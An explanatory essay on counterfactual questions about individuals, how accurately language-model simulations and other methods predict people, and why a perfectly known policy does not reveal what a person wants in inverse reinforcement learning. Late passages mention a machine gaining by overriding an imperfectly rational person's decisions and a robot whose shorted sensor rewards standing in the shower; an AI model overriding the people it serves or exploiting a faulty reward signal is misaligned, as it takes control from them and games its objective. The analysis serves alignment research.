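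Suppose that by evening no cat has come and she has stayed in her chair. What happened that afternoon is now evidence about what she would have done if a cat had come. In the morning, the probability that she would stand if a cat came was 0.5 under both models. By evening, the probability that she would have stood is 0 under model A and 1 under model B. Because no cat came, nobody will ever be able to check what she would have done that afternoon.

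So someone who only needs to predict how a person will respond to future situations can usually do without the missing outcome. Explaining a past event or assigning blame for it is different, and Dawid admits in the interview that he hasn't managed to avoid counterfactuals altogether, which he says annoys him.

### Why trying again doesn't recover the missing outcome

Holland explains that testing the woman with and without a cat, a few minutes apart, can settle the question only under two conditions. Her response must not depend on when the trial happens (temporal stability), and the earlier trial must not have changed her (causal transience). Both conditions often hold for a light switch, but they may fail for the woman. If a cat visits her at three and the experimenter then takes it away to see what she does without one, she may get up to look for it. If he starts without a cat, by ten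 past three she may have finished her paragraph or begun to wonder why he is standing on the landing.

Even if she forgot each trial completely, repeating it would help only if U stayed the same. If her mood changes at random between trials, the results again show only how often she stands with a cat and how often she stands without one. But if U stays the same for two trials, one with a cat and one without, and the first doesn't affect the second, the results show which model is right. Under model A she does the same thing both times, and under model B she does the opposite the second time.

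Pearl relies on this kind of stability when he says the aspirin question is testable. He takes the question to be whether someone whose headache went away after an aspirin will benefit from aspirin next time, which researchers could find out by following people through many headaches. He accepts that this assumes people's characteristics don't change, but says the assumption is testable in principle. For example, if the woman stays seated on every afternoon when no cat visits, her relevant characteristics are probably stable, though a cat's visit might still change them. But in the scenario she stands on half of those afternoons, so unless that is due to chance, something about her or her surroundings must vary.

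Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich make a similar assumption about stable individual factors so that they can use counterfactuals to choose future treatments. When that assumption holds, what someone did last time can improve a prediction about the next occasion. But researchers then test a conditional forecast about the next headache, and the result is evidence about the last headache only to the extent that the two were alike.

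A computer program can avoid these problems, because someone can restore its saved state, change one input and run it again with the same random numbers. But Beckers, who has analysed large language models as causal models, says people usually regard the random number generator in such a program as an implementation detail to ignore. On that view, the correct answer is the probability of each output the model might have produced, and the rerun gives only one of those outputs. So even with a perfect rerun, the questioner has to decide whether to hold the random numbers fixed.

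## How accurately can individual behaviour be predicted?

Researchers can test conditional forecasts about particular people by counting how often they come true. They have mostly tested forecasts of survey answers and choices in experiments rather than everyday behaviour. Much of the recent work uses large language models to imitate specific real people.

### Simulating people from interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. They then took a personality test, played games for money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues gave a language model their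 interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

In the first version of the study, the simulations matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' survey answers. When the participants took the survey again, they matched 81.25 per cent of their own earlier answers, a figure called their test-retest consistency. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a normalised accuracy of 0.85, and reported that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Nearly a third of the simulations' answers were wrong, though the 85 per cent figure is easy to misread as the share they got right.

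A 2026 revision of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds baselines that make the score easier to judge. The third column of the table shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency. The last column rescales each result so that 0% is the score for always giving the most common answer and 100% is the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Matches the person's first answers | Normalised | Share of the gap closed |
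|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

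Someone who knows nothing about a participant can get a normalised score of 75 per cent by always guessing the most popular answer. Knowing the participant's age, sex, race and politics adds almost nothing. The interview raises the score to 87 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because it closes only about half the gap between 75 and 100 per cent.

Some of the correct answers are also facts about participants' circumstances rather than predictions of their choices. For example, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work, but this doesn't show that it can predict what she would do in a new situation. According to Park and colleagues, participants gave the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview, and said enough for it to be inferred in about four in ten. Park and colleagues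 did remove 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. After the data collection and first analyses, three of them founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.

### Digital twins on new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and preferences. They then gave a language model most of each person's answers to create a "digital twin", a simulation meant to answer new questions as that person would. They tested the twins on 17 tasks they had held back, mostly classic experiments on judgement and decision-making.

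A twin got partial credit for an answer close to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 when the person said 5 is one step off out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins scored 71.72 per cent on average, and the people themselves scored 81.72 per cent when they repeated the tasks two weeks or more later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of about 88 per cent. But random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, which gives a normalised score of about 72 per cent.

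The twins also made systematic mistakes. One task described a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5 per cent. About 45 per cent of the human participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of their twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article on social media. The researchers compared twins given each person's full set of answers with twins given only demographic details and with a model given no personal information.

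| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's character and abilities improved accuracy by only 0.002 over basic demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved the correlation more, because correlation measures how well predictions track differences between people rather than how close each prediction is. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Predictions from demographics might be 3 for both, while predictions from the full set of answers might be 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second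 pair shows which person feels less in control. A correlation of about 0.2 means that predictions from the full set do this only slightly better than chance.

The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to the answers of the people they were meant to copy. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models simulated 30 people's responses to the statement "I don't like changes". For 29 of the models, the simulated people differed from one another less than the real people did. The models relied heavily on one line in each person's profile, and tended to portray people as disliking change if they had said that the changes in question weren't relevant to them.

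The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. They found the same problem in simulations from demographics, which agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person only 61 per cent. But when the model had both the interview and the survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent, so a language model can pick up something particular to an individual.

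The newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.232. The questions may matter more, because the General Social Survey is one of the best-known surveys in social science, and a language model may have read a great deal about how different kinds of Americans answer it. Peng and colleagues found signs of this leakage. Their twins showed the effect one would expect from the published literature in a classic experiment on default options, but not in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. Simulations of famous people have a similar problem, because the model may have read their interviews. *InterviewSim* (2026), which covers 100 public figures, therefore separates questions by whether they date from before or after the end of one model's training data, but even in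 a later interview people may repeat what they said in earlier ones.

Some tests don't require a match with the person's actual answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) says that no set of inputs fully captures a person, and asks only that a twin behave in a way that a similar person might. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven people who have known someone for at least three years rank that person's real reply and several simulated ones by how plausible they are. That may be enough for a company testing an advertisement. But passing either test doesn't show that a simulation got this woman's reaction right, since a woman very like her might leave the cat alone, and her own friends might find either reaction plausible.

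### Choices with something at stake

Questionnaires record what people say, so the study by Park and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour in five games where participants could win real money, for example by deciding how much to share with someone else. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off each prediction was. Random guesses were off by 0.39 on average, and predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. In the revised study, simulations based on two-hour conversations about each participant's life were off by between 0.27 and 0.29, which is about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everybody.

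The first version reported a seemingly good correlation of 0.66 for the games. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculate correlations across the questions each person answers, not across people. If nearly everyone gives more in one game than in another, a simulation that reproduces this pattern will correlate well with almost any participant without distinguishing between them.

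Participants were fairly inconsistent themselves. Their choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average, so predicting a person's choice from their own choice on another occasion gives only a quarter less error than predicting the average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is involved. For example, the woman might describe herself in an interview as an animal lover and still shut the door on the cat.

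Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, later published in *Nature*) trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices instead of their life stories. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, the training data include more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur isn't a copy of any one person, but researchers can add information about an individual to it. Peng and colleagues tried this and found that Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the reason may be the older model Centaur is built on, the way they presented the questions, or tasks unlike those in its training.

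Most criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without modelling cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching people's answers can't show that a model works as people do. Neither objection makes Centaur's predictions less accurate. A forecaster who has noticed that the woman always ignores visitors before lunch can predict what she will do at eleven without knowing why. But not knowing the reason makes the forecaster more likely to be wrong when it no longer applies.

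### Why people disagree with their own answers

Participants in both retest studies matched only about four-fifths of their earlier answers. There are at least three possible explanations for this, so it does not necessarily mean that there is no correct answer about what a person would say to the remaining fifth of the questions.

Suppose the woman says in June that she would stroke a cat that came into the office, and two weeks later says she wouldn't. Her answer may be a matter of chance, so that she could have said either in exactly the same state. She may have changed, perhaps because a cat scratched her in the meantime. Or the situation may be different, because she is in a hurry this time or takes "a cat" to mean a stray. Only chance counts against there being a single correct answer to what she would say on a given occasion. If she or the situation has changed, what she would say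 in June and what she would say two weeks later are separate questions, and each may have its own correct answer.

Test-retest consistency can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for how well anyone could predict her. The table shows three people who answer a long list of yes-or-no questions twice and give the same answer both times to 80 per cent of them. The forecaster knows everything relevant about them at the time of the first survey and predicts their answers to it.

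| How the person answers | Best possible accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her usual answer with a chance of 0.89 each time | 89% | 111% |
| Has a fixed answer to 60% of the questions and a 50–50 chance of either answer to the rest | 80% | 100% |
| Has a definite answer to every question each time, but changes a fifth of them between surveys | 100% | 125% |

In the first row, she can agree with herself by repeating either her usual answer or the unusual one, so the probability is 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.80. A forecaster who always predicts her usual answer does better than her own second attempt, because the forecaster never gives the unusual one. So a simulation can have a normalised score of 100 per cent without being perfect, or even as good as possible. The third person's answers were completely determinate on both occasions, yet her test-retest consistency is the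 same as the others'.

There is a little evidence about which explanation is right. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with earlier studies in which Americans had taken the General Social Survey three times, at two-year intervals. For 108 of these questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability in the earlier studies. One would expect this if people and their circumstances gradually change, although the two measures aren't quite the same and people may also remember their answers from two weeks before. The comparison doesn't explain why anyone is inconsistent over two weeks, which might be partly due to noise in the brain or to something like a bad night's sleep.

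### Predicting how lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which 160 teams used detailed data from a study that had followed families from the birth of a child. The teams tried to predict six outcomes, including the children's school grades and whether the family would face eviction. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. For each outcome, the error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which technique the team used.

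Lundberg and other researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) concludes that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The researchers distinguish learning error, which arises when an algorithm fails to find the patterns in the data, from irreducible error, which would remain even if it found them all. In Nautilus, Lundberg gives the example of a parent's unexpected death, which no method could foresee from information such as the family's income.

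"Irreducible" sounds as if it means "due to chance", but it only means that the available data can't remove the error. Suppose a forecaster knows that the woman is fond of cats and strokes 70 per cent of those that come in. The best forecast from this information is 0.7. If we use the same squared penalty as for the neighbour's forecasts, its average error is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose a woman strokes 70 per cent of the cats she meets. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Of this, 0.04 is learning error, and the other 0.21 is irreducible given what the forecaster knows. Now suppose the woman has a deadline on half of all afternoons, and that she strokes every cat on free afternoons but only 40 per cent on the others. A forecaster who knows about the deadlines can predict 1 on free afternoons, with no error, and 0.4 on deadline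 afternoons, with an average squared error of 0.24. The irreducible error across all afternoons falls from 0.21 to 0.12, although the woman has not changed.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes a similar objection to treating the division between reducible and irreducible error as fixed. More data might reduce the 0.12 to zero, or some of it might remain no matter how much we learned. Only the second would mean that chance plays a part in what she does. We can't tell from the Fragile Families results which is true of the families.

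Predicting a child's grades years in advance is also harder than predicting what someone will do when a cat walks in, because the forecaster has to predict events in between, such as deaths, job losses and changes of school, as well as how the family would respond to them. With the cat, the forecaster is told the situation and has to predict only the response.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

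The obvious person to ask what someone would do is that person. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) examines how well people predict their own good deeds. In one of its studies, as described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 90 per cent of the eligible voters in a large class of students said they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Other students, who knew a few facts about them, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted that 67 per cent would vote, and 61 per cent actually did.

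Of the students, 90 per cent said they would vote, but only 61 per cent did, so at most 71 per cent predicted their own behaviour correctly. The figure could be as low as 51 per cent if everyone who said they wouldn't vote did so after all.

These percentages don't show that other people know us better than we know ourselves. The other students' overall figure was nearly correct, but they may still have been wrong about who would vote. If each of them gave a plain yes or no about one student, anywhere from 28 to 94 per cent of them could have been right, given the totals of 67 and 61 per cent. To find out whether a stranger can predict a particular student better than the student can, we would need to compare the forecasts with the outcomes one by one.

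In another study that The Psychologist describes, 83 per cent of students said they would buy a daffodil for charity, but they expected only 56 per cent of their peers to buy one. The two predictions can't both be accurate, because the students and their peers are the same people.

*On the psychology of self-prediction* reviews some reasons for this optimism. People tend to picture an idealised, simplified version of the future event, overlook the many other ways it could go, and give too much weight to their current goals. Asked about the cat, the woman may imagine a quiet afternoon and a clean, friendly animal. When a cat arrives, she may be late with a document and the cat may be wet. Part of her mistake would then be about the situation rather than herself, and she might have predicted correctly if the questioner had mentioned the deadline and the rain.

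What she says she would do is evidence of what she would do, but saying it doesn't make it true. A simulation could predict perfectly that she would say "I'd ignore it" and still mislead anyone who wanted to know what would happen to the cat. The difference between what people say they would do and what they would actually do would also matter if an AI system took advice from simulated people.

### What a forecaster's record says about whether there is an answer

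A forecaster's good record limits how much a person's behaviour can depend on chance. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether the woman will stroke the cat on each of many visits, using only what can be known before the cat arrives and keeping the predictions private, and is right 95 per cent of the time. If she has a chance c of stroking the cat on a particular visit, the best strategy is to predict the likelier act, and the chance of being right is then the larger of c and 1 − c. Nobody can beat the average of this larger figure across the visits in the long run except by luck, so the average must be at least about 0.95.

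Inaccurate predictions don't establish how much of a person's behaviour is due to chance. A stranger might be wrong about someone half the time even if the state of the world fixed everything that person did. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the best method predicted about 75 per cent of survey answers correctly. Chance therefore can't have played a very large part in those answers overall, but the errors in the other 25 per cent could be due to chance, missing information or a poor model.

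A record of correct forecasts can provide evidence about situations that never occurred. Suppose the forecaster seals two predictions in separate envelopes every morning, one for what the woman will do at three o'clock if a cat comes in and one for what she will do if none does. An experimenter then tosses a coin to decide whether to bring in a cat, and opens only the envelope that applies. If the opened predictions are right a thousand afternoons in a row, the unopened ones are probably nearly all right too, because the choice of which to open was random. Such a forecaster could distinguish between the two models that fitted every experiment in the previous section, because the two predictions would always match under one model and always differ under the other.

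This assumes that the predictions in the unopened envelopes are either right or wrong. Adams thinks that nothing could make a statement about an unperformed free act true. Someone who agrees with him can accept the forecaster's perfect record and still say that the unopened envelopes contain only very well-supported probabilities. The record would still make it hard to believe that she could easily have done something else on those afternoons.

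Nobody has a record like that on the kind of questions researchers ask. But researchers choose questions on which people differ, since a survey that everyone answered the same way would have little point. Their results therefore make people look less predictable than they are in everyday life. A colleague who has shared an office with the woman for years may not know whether she would stroke a strange cat on a busy afternoon, but could predict with great confidence that she wouldn't throw it out of the window.

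## Why does knowing everything a person would do not settle what they want?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who can predict the woman perfectly still can't work out what she wants. They assume that he knows what she would do if a cat came in, if it came in while she was on the phone, and in every other situation she could face, so he would learn nothing by watching her. They also assume that he knows how likely each of her actions is to lead to each new situation.

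Their target was inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers give a machine the reward function, and it learns by trial and error to score highly. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of the inverse method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

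The method depends on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do, usually that they choose whatever scores highest, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving in to the same temptation every day, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat this process, the planner, as unknown too. The observer knows the policy π and has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Any such pair is a decomposition of the policy.

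### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

For example, suppose the reward function R gives 1 for throwing a cat out of the window and −1 for anything else. A woman who strokes every cat she meets could have this reward function if her planner makes her stroke cats regardless of what she wants. The proof also holds if her policy gives probabilities instead of definite acts.

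Banning planners that ignore rewards would make little difference, because a planner could produce a sensible policy for every other reward function and produce π only when it receives R.

The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce her policy at all, it does so from some reward function. An observer who assumes she is perfectly rational will therefore find a reward function that fits her policy, and so will an observer who assumes she always does the worst thing she can. Nothing she does will ever prove either of them wrong.

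The same gap appears if the observer uses probabilities. He wants to know how likely her policy would be if she had a certain reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. To calculate it he needs P(p), the probability of each planner before he considers her behaviour, and her behaviour can't supply that. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

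### Three decompositions that explain nothing

Suppose the woman strokes the cat when there is one and types when there isn't. With no cat in the room, "stroking" would mean reaching into empty air. The table shows three planners that reproduce this behavior exactly.

| Planner | Reward function | Cat in the room | No cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stroking 1, typing 0: she strokes | Stroking 0, typing 1: she types |
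| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stroking −1, typing 0: she strokes | Stroking 0, typing −1: she types |
| Indifferent: ignores the scores | 0 for everything | She strokes | She types |

These decompositions are degenerate, because each copies the policy into the planner or the reward function. With the greedy planner, she wants to do everything she does, including knocking coffee over the keyboard. With the anti-greedy planner, she always acts against her own wishes. With the indifferent planner, she doesn't want anything.

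A machine that tried to help her would behave very differently depending on which account of her wants it adopted. It might help her do whatever she was about to do, including spilling the coffee. It might instead try to prevent everything she does, or have no reason to do anything for her.

### She likes cats, or she can't resist them

Those three are implausible as accounts of a person, but plausible accounts can disagree too. Suppose a cat stays in the office while someone strokes it and leaves if everyone ignores it. Perhaps the woman likes having a cat there and strokes it to make it stay. Or perhaps she dislikes cats and would be happier if she kept typing until it left, but she strokes them compulsively, as other people bite their nails. Each minute with a cat in the room scores +1 if she likes cats and −1 if she dislikes them, and each minute without one scores 0. The two reward functions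 are exact opposites, but she behaves the same way under both.

Her other behavior doesn't settle the matter either, because the observer already knows everything she would do and the theorem applies to all of it. If she would shut the door on hearing a cat on the stairs, that suggests she dislikes cats, but she may love them and be anxious about her work. If she would leave it open, her compulsion may begin when she hears the cat. What she would say if someone asked her is also part of her policy, and she might be too embarrassed to admit to a compulsion. These explanations become less plausible as they get more elaborate, but the observer's sense of what is plausible doesn't come from her policy.

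Suppose an AI system controls the office door, and the neighbour's cat would spend 100 minutes a month in the office if it could always get in. The table shows her monthly total.

| What the AI does | If she likes cats | If she dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| Always lets the cat in | +100 | −100 |
| Always keeps it out | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | +50 on average | −50 on average |

Regret is the difference between the best total the AI could have achieved for her and the total it achieves. If the AI wrongly decides that she dislikes cats, she gets 0 instead of 100. If it wrongly decides that she likes them, she gets −100 instead of 0. The regret is 100 in both cases. If the AI decides by tossing a coin, the average regret is 50, whether or not she likes cats.

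No strategy can guarantee a regret below 50. Let M be the highest total the AI could achieve if she likes cats, m the lowest, and v the total it does achieve. Its regret is M − v. If she dislikes cats, every total changes sign, so the best possible is −m, the AI achieves −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m. Here M is 100 and m is 0, so at least one of the regrets must be 50 or more.

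*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of argument to machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, water short-circuits a household robot's sensor, so the robot gets a maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether showers are good or the sensor is broken. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a machine that knows only a person's policy. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the greatest regret that any strategy could have produced.

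This bound describes the worst case, and a machine can do much better. If the AI has good reason to be 95 per cent confident that she likes cats, letting them in has an expected regret of only 5. But her policy alone can't justify that confidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves something similar about records of a person's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records has at least a one in two chance of error in one of those worlds. More records of the same kind don't help. Reliable statements of preference could help, but someone has to decide which statements are reliable.

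A machine that wrongly inferred that she dislikes cats might also do more than operate a door. It would treat her stroking them as a fault and might try to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whenever a person is less than fully rational, a machine built to maximise her reward function can gain by overriding her decisions. That incentive would remain even if the machine had her true reward function.

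### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, doesn't rule out the degenerate decompositions, even though they look contrived.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Applying any decomposition's planner to its reward function yields the policy. A program for any decomposition therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate decompositions are almost as simple as the policy. The greedy one, for example, needs only the policy, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest score.

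Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each extra instruction takes 100 bits. Every decomposition then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100. Even the simplest decomposition can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

Simplicity also fails to show whether she likes cats or dislikes them. Take any decomposition (p, R), and let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every score and then does what p would do. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). If we now reverse the signs in the reward function as well, the two reversals cancel out:

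−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So for any account in which she likes cats and acts sensibly, there is another of nearly the same length in which she hates cats and reliably does what she hates, because an instruction to choose the option with the highest score is no shorter than an instruction to choose the one with the lowest.

A difference of a few bits may still matter. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in an explanation's length halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But the correct account is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, because which one is shorter depends on the programming language.

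Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the choice of language is a weakness in the argument. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible decomposition is the single character 0 and every other program is very long. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, though "reasonable" has no settled definition. Still, anyone who designed a language to favour the right answer would already have to know that answer.

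Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner does well because it never uses the reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy decomposition, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

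### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

The argument so far shows that the sensible decomposition can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is considerably more complex, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. To prove it, they would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one could probably search for the sensible decomposition directly.

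Their main argument uses a bias function, which can be calculated from any decomposition and measures how far the person falls short of her own goals in each situation. In the cat example, the bias function is zero everywhere if she likes cats, but if she dislikes them, it shows a loss for every minute she spends stroking one. Her policy is the same in both cases, so the bias function must contain information that the policy doesn't.

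Describing all of a person's biases would take a great deal of information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A decomposition that accounts for this bias has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers influence this person for each kind of product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. With the greedy planner, by contrast, the bias function is zero everywhere and takes almost no space to describe.

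They add that judgements about what counts as a mistake depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians tend to explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about the rational choice in some well-known puzzles about gambling, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular sensible decomposition would therefore reflect the judge as well as the woman. People have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

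The weakest point in the conjecture is that the woman's behaviour may really come from something like a planner and a reward function in her brain. The shortest program for her policy might then work by running them, which would make the sensible decomposition about as simple as the policy. But the degenerate decompositions are always about that simple too, so the sensible one would only tie with them. Occam's razor therefore could not identify what she wants even if the conjecture were false.

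### An older and milder ambiguity

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already pointed out in 2000, in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, that behaviour doesn't determine a single reward function. But they assumed that the observed person or machine acts optimally, so only the reward function was unknown.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the older problem into two parts. One is the choice of units, which they call representational unidentifiability and regard as superficial. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding five to each, never changes which policy is best, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts money in dollars or cents. They treat a reward function that gives everything the same score as a special case, because any behaviour is optimal for someone who doesn't care what happens,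 so no experiment can rule out that indifference.

The other part, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the observer hasn't seen enough. If the woman strokes a cat that is sitting at her feet, and she plans optimally, then she likes stroking it at least as much as typing, but the observer can't tell how much more. He could find out by putting the cat across the room, then at the end of the corridor, and seeing how far she will go. If he halves the range of possible answers each time, ten trials will narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment however he likes needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to learn as much about the reward function as anyone could.

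Knowing everything a person would do doesn't settle what they want if we don't know how their wants lead to actions. A woman who walks the length of a corridor to stroke a cat may love cats very much or have a very strong compulsion.

| What is ambiguous | Example | Does seeing her in more environments help? |
|---|---|---|
| The units | Scores of 1 and 2, or 10 and 20 | No, but it doesn't affect any choice |
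| The reward function, if she acts optimally | How much she prefers stroking to typing | Yes |
| The reward function and the planner together | Whether she likes cats or strokes them from compulsion | Not necessarily, even if he sees every environment |

### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

In most recent theory, researchers assume that the planner is known and work out exactly how much can then be learned. A popular choice is the softmax planner, which makes better actions more likely but gives every action some chance. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, which is its score plus whatever good or harm it does later. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy then depends only on differences between the values of actions available in the same situation.

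This matters for the cat. Suppose the woman strokes a cat 70 per cent of the time and types 30 per cent of the time, and that neither choice has any later effects. With a softmax planner, the difference between the two scores must be

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The scores could be 0.85 for stroking and 0 for typing. They could also be −4.15 and −5, in which case she hates having a cat in the room and strokes it because typing beside it would be worse. So even an observer who knew exactly how she makes decisions couldn't tell from these choices whether she would rather the cat had stayed away.

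*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a policy of this kind. Leaving out the time steps, it is

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here v can be any function that gives each situation a number, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what may follow, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this freedom potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this freedom is a property of the model, so no better estimation method can remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general version, in which scores for things that never happen can also take any value. Researchers can get a single answer by adopting a convention, for example that typing always scores 0, but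 they didn't learn that convention from the woman.

Other people's behaviour can also limit what we can learn about what a person wants. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers someone responding to another player. If the other player never changes strategy, her responses reveal only her average reward against that strategy, and it can be impossible to recover her full reward function.

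Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward function is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that with the standard planners it is harmless as long as people use the reward function in the environment where they learned it. If cats come and go by themselves and a machine only advises the woman on whether to stroke them, it can score stroking and not stroking as 0.85 and 0 or as −4.15 and −5, because stroking scores higher either way. If the machine takes control of the door, the environment is new and the two sets of scores lead to opposite decisions. The paper also proves that even when the new environment is only slightly different, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as possible in the new one.

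At least this problem can be solved if the observer actually knows her planner, because he can let her control the door and see what she does.

### What happens if the assumed planner is slightly wrong?

In practice nobody knows a person's planner exactly, and Skalse and Abate find that the effect of a mistake depends on what the mistake is. An observer who wrongly assumes a softmax planner can still work out which policy would be best for the person, provided that her best action is always her most likely one and that she sometimes takes each of the others. A woman who usually strokes cats against her own interests doesn't meet that condition. An observer who wrongly assumes that a person is perfectly optimal has no such guarantee. For all the standard planners, a small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how her environment works, can lead to a very large mistake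 about what she wants.

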